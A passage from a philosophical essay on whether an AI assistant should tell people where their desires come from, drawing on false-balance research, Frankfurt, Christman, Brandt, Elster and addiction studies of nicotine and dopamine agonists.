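Boykoff and Boykoff judged that articles came closest to the science when they gave both views but emphasised the human contribution to global warming. By that measure, most coverage misrepresented the science.

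The habit of balance does not fully explain these numbers. In 1988 and 1989, most articles stressed the human contribution, although reporters presumably valued balance then too. Coverage changed around 1990, when the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent. Balance can distort the news only if someone supplies the other side, and interested parties may pay for that. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which industry opponents of climate action would recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. One of the plan's measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

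Coverage later improved a great deal. McAllister, Daly and colleagues read 4,856 articles for *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021). The articles were published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, 150 (about 6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 denied climate change or played down the human role in it.

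The drop from 53% to 6% exaggerates the improvement, because the two studies sampled different articles. The later study covered more countries, left out two of the four original newspapers, and included letters and editorials, whose writers have no duty to be balanced. But its three American newspapers had false balance rates of about 3% to 7%, so the added countries are unlikely to explain the drop. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket statements that balanced climate coverage is dominant.

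In the same study, Canada's *National Post* was the least accurate newspaper, more because of articles that rejected or minimised human causes (20%) than because of falsely balanced ones (9%). A newspaper can misrepresent the evidence without pretending to be balanced, and so can an assistant that confidently tells everyone that advertising made them want things.

Neither study measured what readers believed. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the blog Inkstain, objects that, according to repeated surveys, the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. If so, balanced coverage had done less harm than Boykoff and Boykoff supposed. To find out whether such coverage changes people's minds, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

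### Experiments on readers

Rietdijk and Archer summarise three experiments of this kind. Corbett and Durfee (2004) gave people articles about a scientific finding on climate. Some articles included a controversy over the finding, while others explained how it fitted with other research. People who read about the controversy were less certain that global warming was happening.

Dixon and Clarke (2012) had participants read articles presenting the case for a link between vaccines and autism, the case against it, both cases, or something unrelated. Those who read both were less certain than the others that there is no link, and more inclined to think that scientists disagreed about it.

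Koehler (2016) tested the obvious remedy of telling people how many experts are on each side. He told participants that experts largely agreed on an issue, but also showed them two experts giving opposite opinions. Seeing the two opinions still made participants less confident that the experts agreed. Terzian's account would predict this, since a disagreement between two experts is some evidence that experts are divided, even alongside a number showing that most agree.

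Other work is more encouraging. Gerken cites a 2015 study by Clarke and colleagues in which people who read about the strength of the evidence on vaccines and the scientific consensus were more certain that vaccines do not cause autism than people who read about the controversy. He also cites Wood and Porter (2019), who tested 10,100 people on 52 divisive topics and found that most accepted factual information even when it challenged their political commitments. These results don't contradict Koehler's, because a clear statement of the evidence may work better than a report of a controversy and still fail to undo the effect of a staged controversy.

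An assistant should consider which explanations it presents together, as well as how it labels them. If it gives two explanations the same space and then remarks that only one has much support, people may remember both explanations better than the remark. Gerken admits, however, that nobody had directly tested his rules when he proposed them. The experiments were also about public controversies. People know more about their own desires than about vaccines, so they may be harder to mislead about them, but they may also be more eager to believe a flattering explanation.

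### Where the comparison with news holds

The claim that nicotine causes dependence is similar to the claim that people are warming the climate. Its truth doesn't depend on what anyone would like to believe, and the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. If the smoker asked about it and the assistant gave him one paragraph for and one against, it would mislead him much as the radio station misled its listeners. The argument from journalism succeeds for claims of this kind, and an assistant should not withhold or dilute what researchers know just to treat his desire the same way as other people's.

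Most causal claims about desires are much less settled, and no international scientific panel reports on questions such as why students want to be rich. A rule to repeat the expert consensus would therefore give assistants little guidance on most desires. Gerken's version still applies, because evidence can be weak or moderate as well as overwhelming. Under it, the assistant could tell the woman who wants a third child that family background has a small average effect, and it would present the student's advertising story as no more than a guess.

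Even strong evidence about a population doesn't settle what explains one person's desire. Nicotine causes dependence, but that doesn't show that dependence explains most of a particular smoker's interest in pouches. He may have cut down to two cigarettes a week and want pouches for a long flight.

The news debate also concerns claims that can't both be true, such as that vaccines cause autism and that they don't, whereas several explanations of a desire can often be true at once. Marketing, dependence and a wish to stop smoking could all have contributed to the smoker's interest, so an assistant that mentions all three has not necessarily created a false balance. It would if it implied that they mattered equally when the evidence suggested otherwise.

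The two cases also differ in who counts as an expert. The magazine editor knew less than the professor about infectious disease, and nothing about his position made up for that. The smoker knows less than a pharmacologist about nicotine, but he knows when he started wanting pouches, what he was doing at the time, and whether he feels better or worse after giving in to a craving. People can be wrong about why they want things, but what he knows is still some of the best evidence an assistant could get, so it should ask him before it explains anything rather than treat him as just another layman.

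### Verdicts and advice

The comparison is weaker when the assistant moves from saying what caused a desire to saying that the cause counts against it. Simion limits her argument to matters of fact and excludes taste, morality and predictions, because it is controversial whether and how claims about them can be true. Whether a desire is worse because it came from an advertisement is at least partly a question of this sort. Galbraith and Hayek agreed that production creates wants but disagreed about what this implied, so more evidence about production would not have ended their argument.

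Evidence can still affect these verdicts. If someone distrusts his desire because he thinks he was hypnotised, proof that he wasn't removes that reason. A verdict may also rest on a logical error, such as the genetic fallacy. An assistant can point out either kind of error without being partisan. But when the facts are clear and thoughtful people still disagree about what they imply, giving each view a fair hearing isn't false balance. Rietdijk and Archer say that in political debates over values, it is often only fair to include minority and non-expert opinions. They also suggest that treating value judgements as a matter only for experts may be a "false imbalance".

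Advice raises the same problem more sharply. In their climate research, Boykoff and Boykoff examined how newspapers covered what to do about global warming as well as what causes it. Of 367 articles on what to do, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to compulsory. They counted this as bias too, reasoning that scientists had agreed on the need for immediate and compulsory action.

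Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the study found real problems in how journalists described the science, but rightly objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can estimate how much a cut in emissions would reduce warming. Whether governments should compel people to make the cut also depends on who pays, how much freedom people lose, and how much they owe to future generations, and expertise in atmospheric physics doesn't make anyone an authority on those questions. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that giving both sides equal weight was a fundamental check on bias when an issue is political or social.

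Suppose two men have smoked for equally long, and an assistant gives both the same accurate account of dependence, marketing and the risks of nicotine pouches. One wants above all to stop breathing smoke and doesn't mind needing nicotine. The other hates being dependent on anything. They agree on every fact, but the first has a good reason to try pouches and the second has a good reason to look for another way to quit. If the assistant advised both men against pouches because the evidence of dependence is strong, it would be using a causal finding to settle a question about what each man values.

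Some advice seems as one-sided as any fact. An assistant could, for example, repeat the FDA's warning to people who don't use tobacco without presenting an opposing view. But that advice is uncontroversial partly because almost everyone who hears it values avoiding dependence and disease. When people want different things, as they do about children, money and religion, evidence about causes cannot resolve the disagreement.

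### Calling a dispute settled too early

An accusation of false balance can be a way to silence people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute made this complaint about the 2004 study in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, calling the study a case for censorship in favour of special interests. The institute was hardly neutral, since it appeared in the study as one of the industry lobby groups that heavily influenced American policy. But dismissing its argument for that reason alone would be the mistake Lewis called Bulverism.

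The complaint fails as an objection to Gerken's rules, because he lets reporters cover dissenters and asks only that they describe the support for each view accurately. It is more troubling as a warning about how people use the term "false balance", because anyone who alleges it has already decided that the evidence is one-sided, and may be wrong about that.

The dispute over monks and their brothers shows how quickly the published evidence can change. Von Pein and colleagues published their objection a year after the original finding. Someone who raised the same doubt in 2022 might have had nothing in print to cite, and an assistant that weighed only published findings could have treated him as a crank, even though his criticism was serious.

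The case is harder when the experts are prejudiced. When Rochlin wrote his questionnaire in 1972, American psychiatrists still officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. If an AI assistant had existed then and followed expert opinion, it would have offered debunking explanations of desire only to gay people, and defended the difference as following the evidence. A rule of equal treatment would have protected gay people better.

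Gerken recommends following the evidence rather than the number of experts who endorse a conclusion, and that is part of the answer. An assistant that checked which studies supported the classification, and whether they had compared gay people with similar straight people, would have had a better chance of seeing its weakness. It would also have had to separate the question of why some people are gay from the judgement that something is wrong with them. Most of the prejudice was in that judgement, which no finding about causes could have established.

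This is only part of the answer, because prejudice also affects which studies researchers carry out and publish. Rietdijk and Archer accept that reporters may have reason to give minority views more attention than their share of expert support warrants, since outsiders sometimes overturn a dominant theory. An assistant could similarly mention a serious objection even when few researchers hold it, and say how well supported it is. The smoker would still learn that nicotine causes dependence, and also that researchers are less sure how much of any one person's desire to smoke is explained by that dependence.

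## The case for letting the person's own standards decide

The two smokers agree about nicotine but not about whether they mind needing it. Their disagreement suggests more generally that the origin of a desire counts against it only by the standards of the person who has it. A woman may learn that she wants a third child partly because her friends have three. If she sees nothing wrong with picking up such wishes from friends, on this view the explanation gives her no reason to distrust the wish. An assistant that accepted this view would try to find out whether the person endorses the desire, and would not rank desires by how suspect their causes look to researchers.

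The view has trouble with people whose upbringing taught them what to endorse. Suppose a twenty-year-old man grew up in a strict religious community, where his parents and teachers told him from the age of four that no life is better than a monk's. As a boy he also wanted to be an engineer, but the community sends nobody to university, and that wish faded. He now wants to enter a monastery and is glad that he wants to. His upbringing produced the desire, and it may well have produced the gladness too.

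### Frankfurt's three addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt uses *will* to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*.

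Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to have the desire but doesn't want to act on it, and he may even make sure he can't. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The kind of endorsement that matters for an assistant is closer to a second-order volition, because the question is whether the person wants the desire to move them to act.

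Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain, so he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls the third addict a *wanton* because he does not care which of his desires he acts on. All animals and very young children are wantons in this sense.

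None of the three addicts is free to have whatever will he wants, since each would act on his craving regardless. But Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, whereas the unwilling addict is not responsible. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the pair is so useful to philosophers because both men lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

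The example also supports the view that a person's own standards decide what a desire's origin means. Each man craves a drug because it changed his body. The unwilling addict can use this explanation to understand that the strength of his craving does not show that he secretly values the drug. The willing addict can accept the same explanation and reasonably not see it as an objection to his desire.

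Frankfurt, however, was writing about freedom and responsibility, not about which desires are worth following. The willing addict may be freely ruining his health. Even if his endorsement of the craving settles whether its origin counts against it, the damage to his liver is still a reason not to act on it.

It can also be hard to tell what someone endorses. Greenspan, a philosopher who used to smoke, recalls no conflict about being a smoker as such. She minded only the smoking itself, because of its ill effects, and would have been content to quit and keep the desire if that had been just as easy. A man who tells an assistant that he wishes he didn't smoke may want to be rid of the craving, or he may just want healthy lungs. An explanation of how nicotine produces cravings bears directly on the first wish, but if he just wants healthy lungs, he mainly needs to know how to stop.

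A craving can also distort what a person says about his own standards. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), distinguishes what people desire from what they value, meaning what they think good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking it would be good at all. Watson adds that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last. He is inclined to call what he desires worthwhile, and once he is calm he regrets having been influenced. If a smoker who has gone all day without a cigarette says that he has no wish to quit, he may be describing the craving more than his values. To follow his standards, an assistant should ask whether he thinks the same at other times.

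### When the same upbringing produced the endorsement

The carpenter easily meets Frankfurt's description of someone who endorses a desire. He wants to enter the monastery, and he wants that desire to be the one that moves him. But his endorsement doesn't seem to independently confirm the desire, since both may have come from the same source. A philosophy teacher at Pomona College raises this problem in course notes, asking whether it matters how a person's desires came to match, and what to think if the cause was outside his control, "such as, say, your upbringing".

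One could go up a level and ask whether the carpenter endorses his own endorsement. But his upbringing may have shaped that attitude as well, and one can ask the same question about every level above it. Frankfurt agrees that the series has no theoretical limit, but he thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If someone wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work, he can properly reply that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

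This stops the series, but it doesn't help much with the carpenter. A thorough upbringing tends to produce people without reservations, so his decisiveness could be another effect of it. On this view, the graduate from a more liberal home, who lies awake wondering whether he is making a mistake, would seem to own his desire less than the carpenter.

Frankfurt would probably accept this result, because he says that people may form second-order volitions on any basis, even capriciously. He also concludes that if someone else deliberately caused a willing addict's addiction, both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. By the same reasoning, the elders may be responsible for the carpenter's endorsement without making it any less his own. Scanlon, another American philosopher, similarly suggests that desires are truly part of people because of their role in people's lives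 or their relation to other desires, rather than because people freely adopted them. The carpenter's desire meets that description if his friendships, daily prayers and plans all fit around it.

A person's standards can be worth consulting even if they came from other people. If people learn most of their wants from others, as Hayek argued, they presumably learn most of their standards that way too. A man from a secular family who finds monasteries absurd did not form that view independently of his upbringing. If an endorsement were worthless whenever other people had caused it, hardly anyone's endorsement would be worth anything, and an assistant would have no standards of the person's own to consult.

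But Frankfurt's account leaves out a difference that seems to matter. Suppose one carpenter's elders answered his questions about God and let him spend summers with cousins in the city, while another's elders beat him whenever he expressed a doubt. If both men are now equally glad to want the monastery, Frankfurt has no grounds for treating their desires differently. One has to look at how the men came to be glad to tell the two cases apart.

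### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, in an article called *Autonomy and Personal History*. He wanted to say when a desire is *autonomous*, meaning roughly that the person governs himself in having it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which come to this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when he paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if he had paid attention.
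2. His lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The graduate would probably pass. Suppose he first thought of becoming a monk after a week's retreat at university, then read a good deal, visited two monasteries and talked to people who had left them. Looking back, he doesn't object to any of this. The theory about celibacy and family land doesn't affect the result, since it isn't part of his own history.

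A different discovery could change the result. He might learn that the chaplain who ran the retreat had orders to recruit three students a year and had praised the "rare spiritual gifts" of every young man there. If the graduate would have resisted had he noticed what the chaplain was doing, his desire fails the first condition, at least so far as the chaplain produced it. He may instead say that the praise was silly and that the silence and the singing drew him. He knows more about this than anyone else, although he may be deceiving himself.

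The carpenter's case depends mainly on the second condition. If his elders answered his questions and let him see other ways of living, his lack of resistance may be a fair sign that he doesn't object to how he acquired the desire. If they beat him for doubting, fear may explain why he didn't resist, and his desire is not autonomous. The carpenter may say the same things to an assistant today in either case. Christman can distinguish the two cases without claiming that anything is wrong with wanting to be a monk, since his conditions don't limit what an autonomous person may want.

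To do this, Christman has to introduce a standard that the carpenter may not share. A man whose elders beat the doubts out of him may be grateful to them and think that children should not question such things, but his desire still fails the second condition. So Christman leaves the content of the standards to the person, but insists that the person must have been able to reflect on them.

The first condition also depends on what someone would have done, which can be impossible to know. The carpenter was four when his parents began to teach him. At that age he couldn't evaluate his upbringing, and if we imagine him with an adult's judgement, we have to decide where that judgement came from. If it came from the community, he would presumably approve of what the community taught him, and if it came from elsewhere, he is no longer the same boy. Christman concedes in *Defending Historical Autonomy*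 (1993), his reply to Mele, that "hypothetical conditions are notoriously problematic" and that any number of irrelevant accidents could affect the result.

He also admits that a person can judge a desire and its history differently. He says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods. A carpenter who left the community in anger could likewise hate how he learned to pray and still love praying. If an assistant told him that his wish to pray was not really his own because he would have resisted the lessons, it would be using one of his judgements to override another that he probably cares about more.

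A desire can also cause trouble when nothing was wrong with how it formed. Mele notices that the conditions, as written, require only past reflection, real or imagined, to be rational. A man who took up smoking at twenty, knowing the risks and enjoying every cigarette, might meet all three conditions even if he now hates the habit and can't control it. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require some rationality in the present too. An assistant would still do better to ask the smoker what he thinks of his desire now, since he is the unwilling addict of Frankfurt's example, even if he began freely.

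### Brandt and the desires that facts would remove

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires with a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, such as when he is about to act. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. The test gives no weight to whether the person currently endorses the desire.

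Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" allows only reflection on available information. The name is misleading, since Brandt did not mean treatment by a therapist. He excluded the influence of a prestigious person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation, because each could bring in someone else's values.

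Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by association, much as a dog learns to associate a bell with food, and that they can unlearn some of them by noticing differences between the original experience and the present one. He listed four ways in which desires go wrong, which Piper sets out in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, with examples:

- A desire may rest on a false belief. Someone wants to be a stockbroker to satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, then finds that they care more about whether he is happy.
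- Advertising or the surrounding culture may have produced it without any experience of the thing itself. Someone looks down on a low-prestige job that he would enjoy if he tried it.
- It may generalise from an untypical case. A dog once bit someone, and he now avoids all dogs.
- Severe deprivation in childhood may have produced it. Someone who grew up poor is driven to accumulate wealth.

The last of these could describe the student who wants to be extremely rich. If she still fears the unpaid bills of her childhood, she might remind herself, each time she pictures her fortune, that an ordinary salary would cover them many times over. Brandt would expect her ambition to weaken if it rested only on that fear. Piper doubts that it would, because thinking about early poverty may strengthen the desire for wealth by giving the person a reason to congratulate herself, or the desire may be too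 deep in her character to remove.

The carpenter's desire to be a monk looks suspicious by Brandt's list, since he got it from his culture and has never spent a week in a monastery. To test it, he would have to picture a monk's life, including the cold chapel at five in the morning and the children he won't have, and an engineer's life in just as much detail. If the desire then faded, it would be irrational, no matter how glad of it he had been.

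The carpenter's desire might not fade, however. Brandt acknowledged that some desires may resist every kind of extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he said that these desires count as rational by his definition. So the harder the elders worked on the carpenter, the more likely his desire is to pass Brandt's test, even though Brandt meant the test to catch desires that a distorted history had produced.

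Sennett makes the same point about addictions and compulsions. If a man eats compulsively although he fully understands the danger, or an alcoholic keeps drinking after he has lost his family, job and friends, then facts don't change his desire, and Brandt must call it rational. Sennett suggests that three categories would be more natural. A desire would be irrational if exposure to the facts changed it, rational if exposure created or strengthened it, and neither if exposure had no effect. This is an improvement, because the carpenter's desire would no longer count as rational just because facts can't change it. But if his desire is neither rational nor irrational, the test gives him no guidance.

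Brandt, like Christman, faces the difficulty of knowing what would happen in circumstances that have not arisen. He tried to limit it by counting a desire as irrational only so far as repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that the word "would" still makes this a claim about an imagined situation. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she also argues that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is different from separating rational desires from irrational ones. Reflection might fail to rid a healthy person of a foolish ambition, or might cause a wise person to lose a good one by dwelling on its drawbacks.

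### Elster's fox

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference *adaptive* if it changes, without the person intending it, because some option is out of reach. He contrasts the fox, who doesn't know what he is doing, with people who deliberately try to shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

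The carpenter may have stopped wanting to be an engineer for the same reason the fox stopped wanting the grapes. He could not go to university, and after a few years he no longer wanted to. Elster need not be persuaded when the carpenter says he is perfectly content, because this process produces contentment. A better sign is whether his preference changes when the option returns. A preference that changed only because of a barrier may change back once the barrier is gone, whereas what a person has learned from experience tends to last. If an uncle offered to pay for a degree and the carpenter found himself reading about bridges until two in the morning, he would have some evidence that his contentment was an adaptation.

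Defenders of adaptive preferences reply that adapting to what is possible is often sensible. A girl who is too short for professional basketball may take up rowing and come to love it. A barrier changed her preference, but it would be silly to tell her that she really wants to play basketball. A fox that loses interest in grapes it can't reach and looks for other food is also better off than one that starves waiting for them. Donald Bruckner argued along these lines in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He separated the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them.

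This convincingly answers anyone who thinks a preference is defective merely because circumstances shaped it. It works less well for the carpenter, whose endorsement may have adapted along with his preference. His situation also differs from the girl's because other people created the barrier and could remove it, and he could apply to a university next year. She gains nothing by continuing to want what height would bring, since she can't grow taller.

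None of these writers can show that the carpenter's desire is sound just from the fact that he approves of it now. Frankfurt denies that he needs to show this. Christman looks for signs that something suppressed the carpenter's ability to reflect, Brandt tests the desire against the facts, and Elster looks at what happens to it when the barrier is removed. Brandt's and Elster's tests have a practical advantage, because the carpenter can learn more facts and look into more options today, whatever happened when he was four.

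### When an assistant should speak and when it should wait

An assistant that followed the person's own standards would explain a desire's origin fully when asked. If the carpenter asks whether he wants to be a monk only because of how he grew up, the assistant could say that his upbringing very probably played a large part, that the same is true of many people who reject religion, and that this doesn't make the desire mistaken. It could then tell him what in his history might give him reason to doubt the desire, such as not having been free to ask questions. If it only reassured him, it would be deciding for him that he shouldn't worry.

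An assistant that follows the person's own standards would also discuss where a desire comes from when the person already disowns it, as a smoker does who hates wanting cigarettes. Given Greenspan's experience, the assistant should first check that the craving is what he minds.

Disowning a desire does not prove that it deserves to be disowned, though. Watson imagines a man who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who sees something good in sex but more in abstinence, this man does not think he gives anything up by resisting them. If he asked an assistant why he has these desires, an accurate answer would be that nearly all adults have them and that they are an ordinary part of human biology, even if a different answer would do more to help him resist. The accurate answer is more likely to vindicate his desires than to discredit them, and if any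 origin deserves a closer look, it is that of the standard by which he condemns himself. A person's standards can decide whether the assistant brings up the causes of a desire, but not what it says about them.

The assistant would wait to explain a desire's origin until the person asks about it or disowns the desire. The graduate who wants a list of monasteries would get it, and so would the carpenter. One reason to wait is that a person may give up a desire only because a source he trusts seems to disapprove of it. Brandt excluded prestige and evaluative language for this reason, and an assistant that volunteers a debunking explanation can easily introduce both.

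One objection is that waiting to be asked fails people who don't know what to ask. The carpenter whose elders beat him for doubting has more reason than the graduate to ask where his vocation came from, but he is less likely to do so. The rule would give the most information to educated, confident people who are used to examining themselves, and the least to people whose upbringing discouraged self-examination.

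The best reply is that an assistant can help such people without debunking anything. Much of what they need to know isn't about where their desires came from. An assistant can tell anyone considering nicotine pouches that nicotine causes dependence, because that is a fact about the effects of using them. It can tell the carpenter what monks do all day, how long he would have before taking final vows, and whether he could study engineering first. These facts would help him decide even if he had grown up somewhere else, and they could help him find out whether the old wish is still there.

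The assistant can also ask an open question, such as "How did you come to want this?" or "What else have you thought of doing?" It could ask the graduate, the student and the mother the same questions, and so pass the reversal test. If the carpenter answers that he has never been allowed to think of anything else, he has raised the subject himself, and the assistant can discuss it.

This reply doesn't help everyone. The carpenter may say that he has never considered another life and never wanted to, and the assistant won't know whether he is describing a settled vocation or repeating what kept him out of trouble as a child. To explain his desire away anyway, it would have to decide from a few lines of text that his upbringing had been too strict. It would often be wrong, and it would probably judge people raised in unfamiliar religions this way more readily than people raised to be lawyers.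 It does better to give him the list of monasteries, tell him what other lives are open to him, and honestly answer any questions he asks later.

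## What addiction research shows about the origin of cravings

Nicotine cravings have a well-understood cause, but that doesn't by itself count against a desire, and researchers disagree about how much people with addictions choose what they do. An assistant should tell the smoker more about his desire than it tells the graduate only if the research gives the smoker a reason to trust his craving less. The best candidate for such a reason is the finding that people can come to want a drug far more than they enjoy it.

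### Wanting more without liking more

For most of the twentieth century, researchers thought that people started taking drugs for pleasure and continued in order to avoid withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) lists facts that this view does not explain. People become addicted to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many people also relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

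The two psychologists proposed a different explanation in 1993, which they call *incentive sensitisation*. It separates liking, the pleasure of having something, from "wanting" (the quotation marks are theirs), the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on a person's attention and behaviour. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, this pull need not involve a conscious goal. A man can therefore "want" a cigarette while sincerely intending never to smoke again.

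The theory runs as follows:

1. Addictive drugs cause a pathway deep in the brain, the mesolimbic system, to release the chemical dopamine.
2. In some people, repeated use with breaks in between makes this system more reactive. Genes, sex and past stress all affect who is susceptible.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking, so the drug's pull grows even if the person enjoys it no more than before.
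4. The brain associates the drug with the places and objects that accompany it. These cues, or just a vivid mental image of taking the drug, then set off bursts of "wanting".
5. The change can last for years after the person stops, so a cue can bring on a craving long after withdrawal has ended.

The third step is surprising because most neuroscientists in the 1980s believed that dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. After experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains, rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system made them pursue food harder, but they didn't appear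 to like it more.

A later experiment completely separated wanting from liking. Researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain, the amygdala, whenever the rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice. These rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant.

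Studies in humans also suggest that wanting a reward is separate from liking it. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek out rewards. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

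People can also "want" a drug without noticing. In one study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one giving salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A smoker's own account of his desire, though useful, may therefore understate how strongly nicotine draws him.

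Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and some prominent addiction researchers disagree with them. Nora Volkow and George Koob have argued that people with addictions have too little dopamine activity, and some brain scans do show weaker responses to drugs in these people. Robinson and Berridge reply that a sensitised brain may show its heightened response only in places the person associates with the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a laboratory finds no heightened response, a defender can always say the laboratory didn't look enough like a place where people take drugs.

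### When a medicine causes the desire

It is hard to show that a drug caused an addicted person's desires, because people who become addicted may have been different beforehand. Treatment for Parkinson's disease is a better test. Doctors prescribe levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

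Most people with Parkinson's would seem unlikely to develop addictions. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that researchers generally describe them as industrious, cautious and introverted. Robinson and Berridge add that unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions.

The largest study, known as DOMINION, appeared in 2010. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients selected at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. At least one of the four compulsions affected 13.6% of patients (17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the rest), according to HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease*. A drug company, Boehringer Ingelheim, paid for part of the study, but any resulting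 bias would more likely have hidden the link than created it.

Early figures from the same study, which MDedge reported from a conference, show a difference between patients on agonists and the others for each behaviour. Binge eating, for example, affected 5.6% of patients on agonists and 1.7% of the others. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar overall difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg (15.4% against 6.9%).

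Doctors decide who receives an agonist, which weakens these comparisons. In DOMINION, compulsions were also more common among younger patients, unmarried patients and smokers, who may have differed from other patients in unmeasured ways.

In *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) tracked 412 French patients for up to six years. Nearly half (47.6%) had a compulsion at some point. The risk rose with the average dose of dopamine agonist and the length of treatment, as one would expect if the drug were the cause. It stayed high in patients who cut their dose, even by more than half. In those who stopped taking the drug, the risk was no longer significantly higher than in patients who had never taken it, though the group who stopped may have been too small to show a remaining difference.

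A randomised trial would give cleaner evidence still, but compulsions are too uncommon for a small trial to settle much. The Medicine Maker describes a recent trial of the agonist pramipexole for depression that had two cases. Even so, the evidence that agonists cause compulsions is far stronger than the evidence for any explanation of the graduate's calling.

Even so, it doesn't show what happened to a particular patient. If the drugs caused the whole gap in DOMINION, about seven of every 17 patients on agonists who had a compulsion would have had one anyway. A patient's own history can give a better estimate. If he never gambled before the prescription, began within months of it, and lost interest after he stopped taking the drug, the drug very probably caused his gambling.

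Such a patient is in the position of Schechter's hypnotised dancer, and learning about the tablets gives him an excellent reason to distrust his passion for slot machines. But the same tablets can produce desires that are harder to dismiss. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, counted "hobbyism" as an impulsive behaviour and found it in 14.7% of patients. It was more common in those taking agonists than in those who had never taken them. Suppose a retired engineer starts an agonist and takes up painting. He paints every day, sells a few pictures and has never enjoyed anything more. His desire may have the same cause as the gambler's, but it is far from clear that he should distrust it. He should if he paints through the night, neglects his wife and no longer enjoys it. A strong causal link is therefore not enough to discredit a desire. It also matters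 whether the desire still matches what the person enjoys and cares about.

### Drug use as a mistake

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to specify when taking a drug goes against a person's preferences. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, so if a man buys cigarettes, they conclude that he wanted them more than anything else he could have bought. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel built a model in which an addict's choice is frequently a mistake. They explained it without the mathematics in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005).

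In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode he picks the option he most prefers, which may include the drug. In the "hot" mode he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on how much he has used the drug in the past, how he lives, and which cues he happens to encounter. Going to parties is more fun than staying at home but exposes him to more cues. He knows all this, and in the cold mode he plans around it, for example by staying away from bars or checking himself into a clinic.

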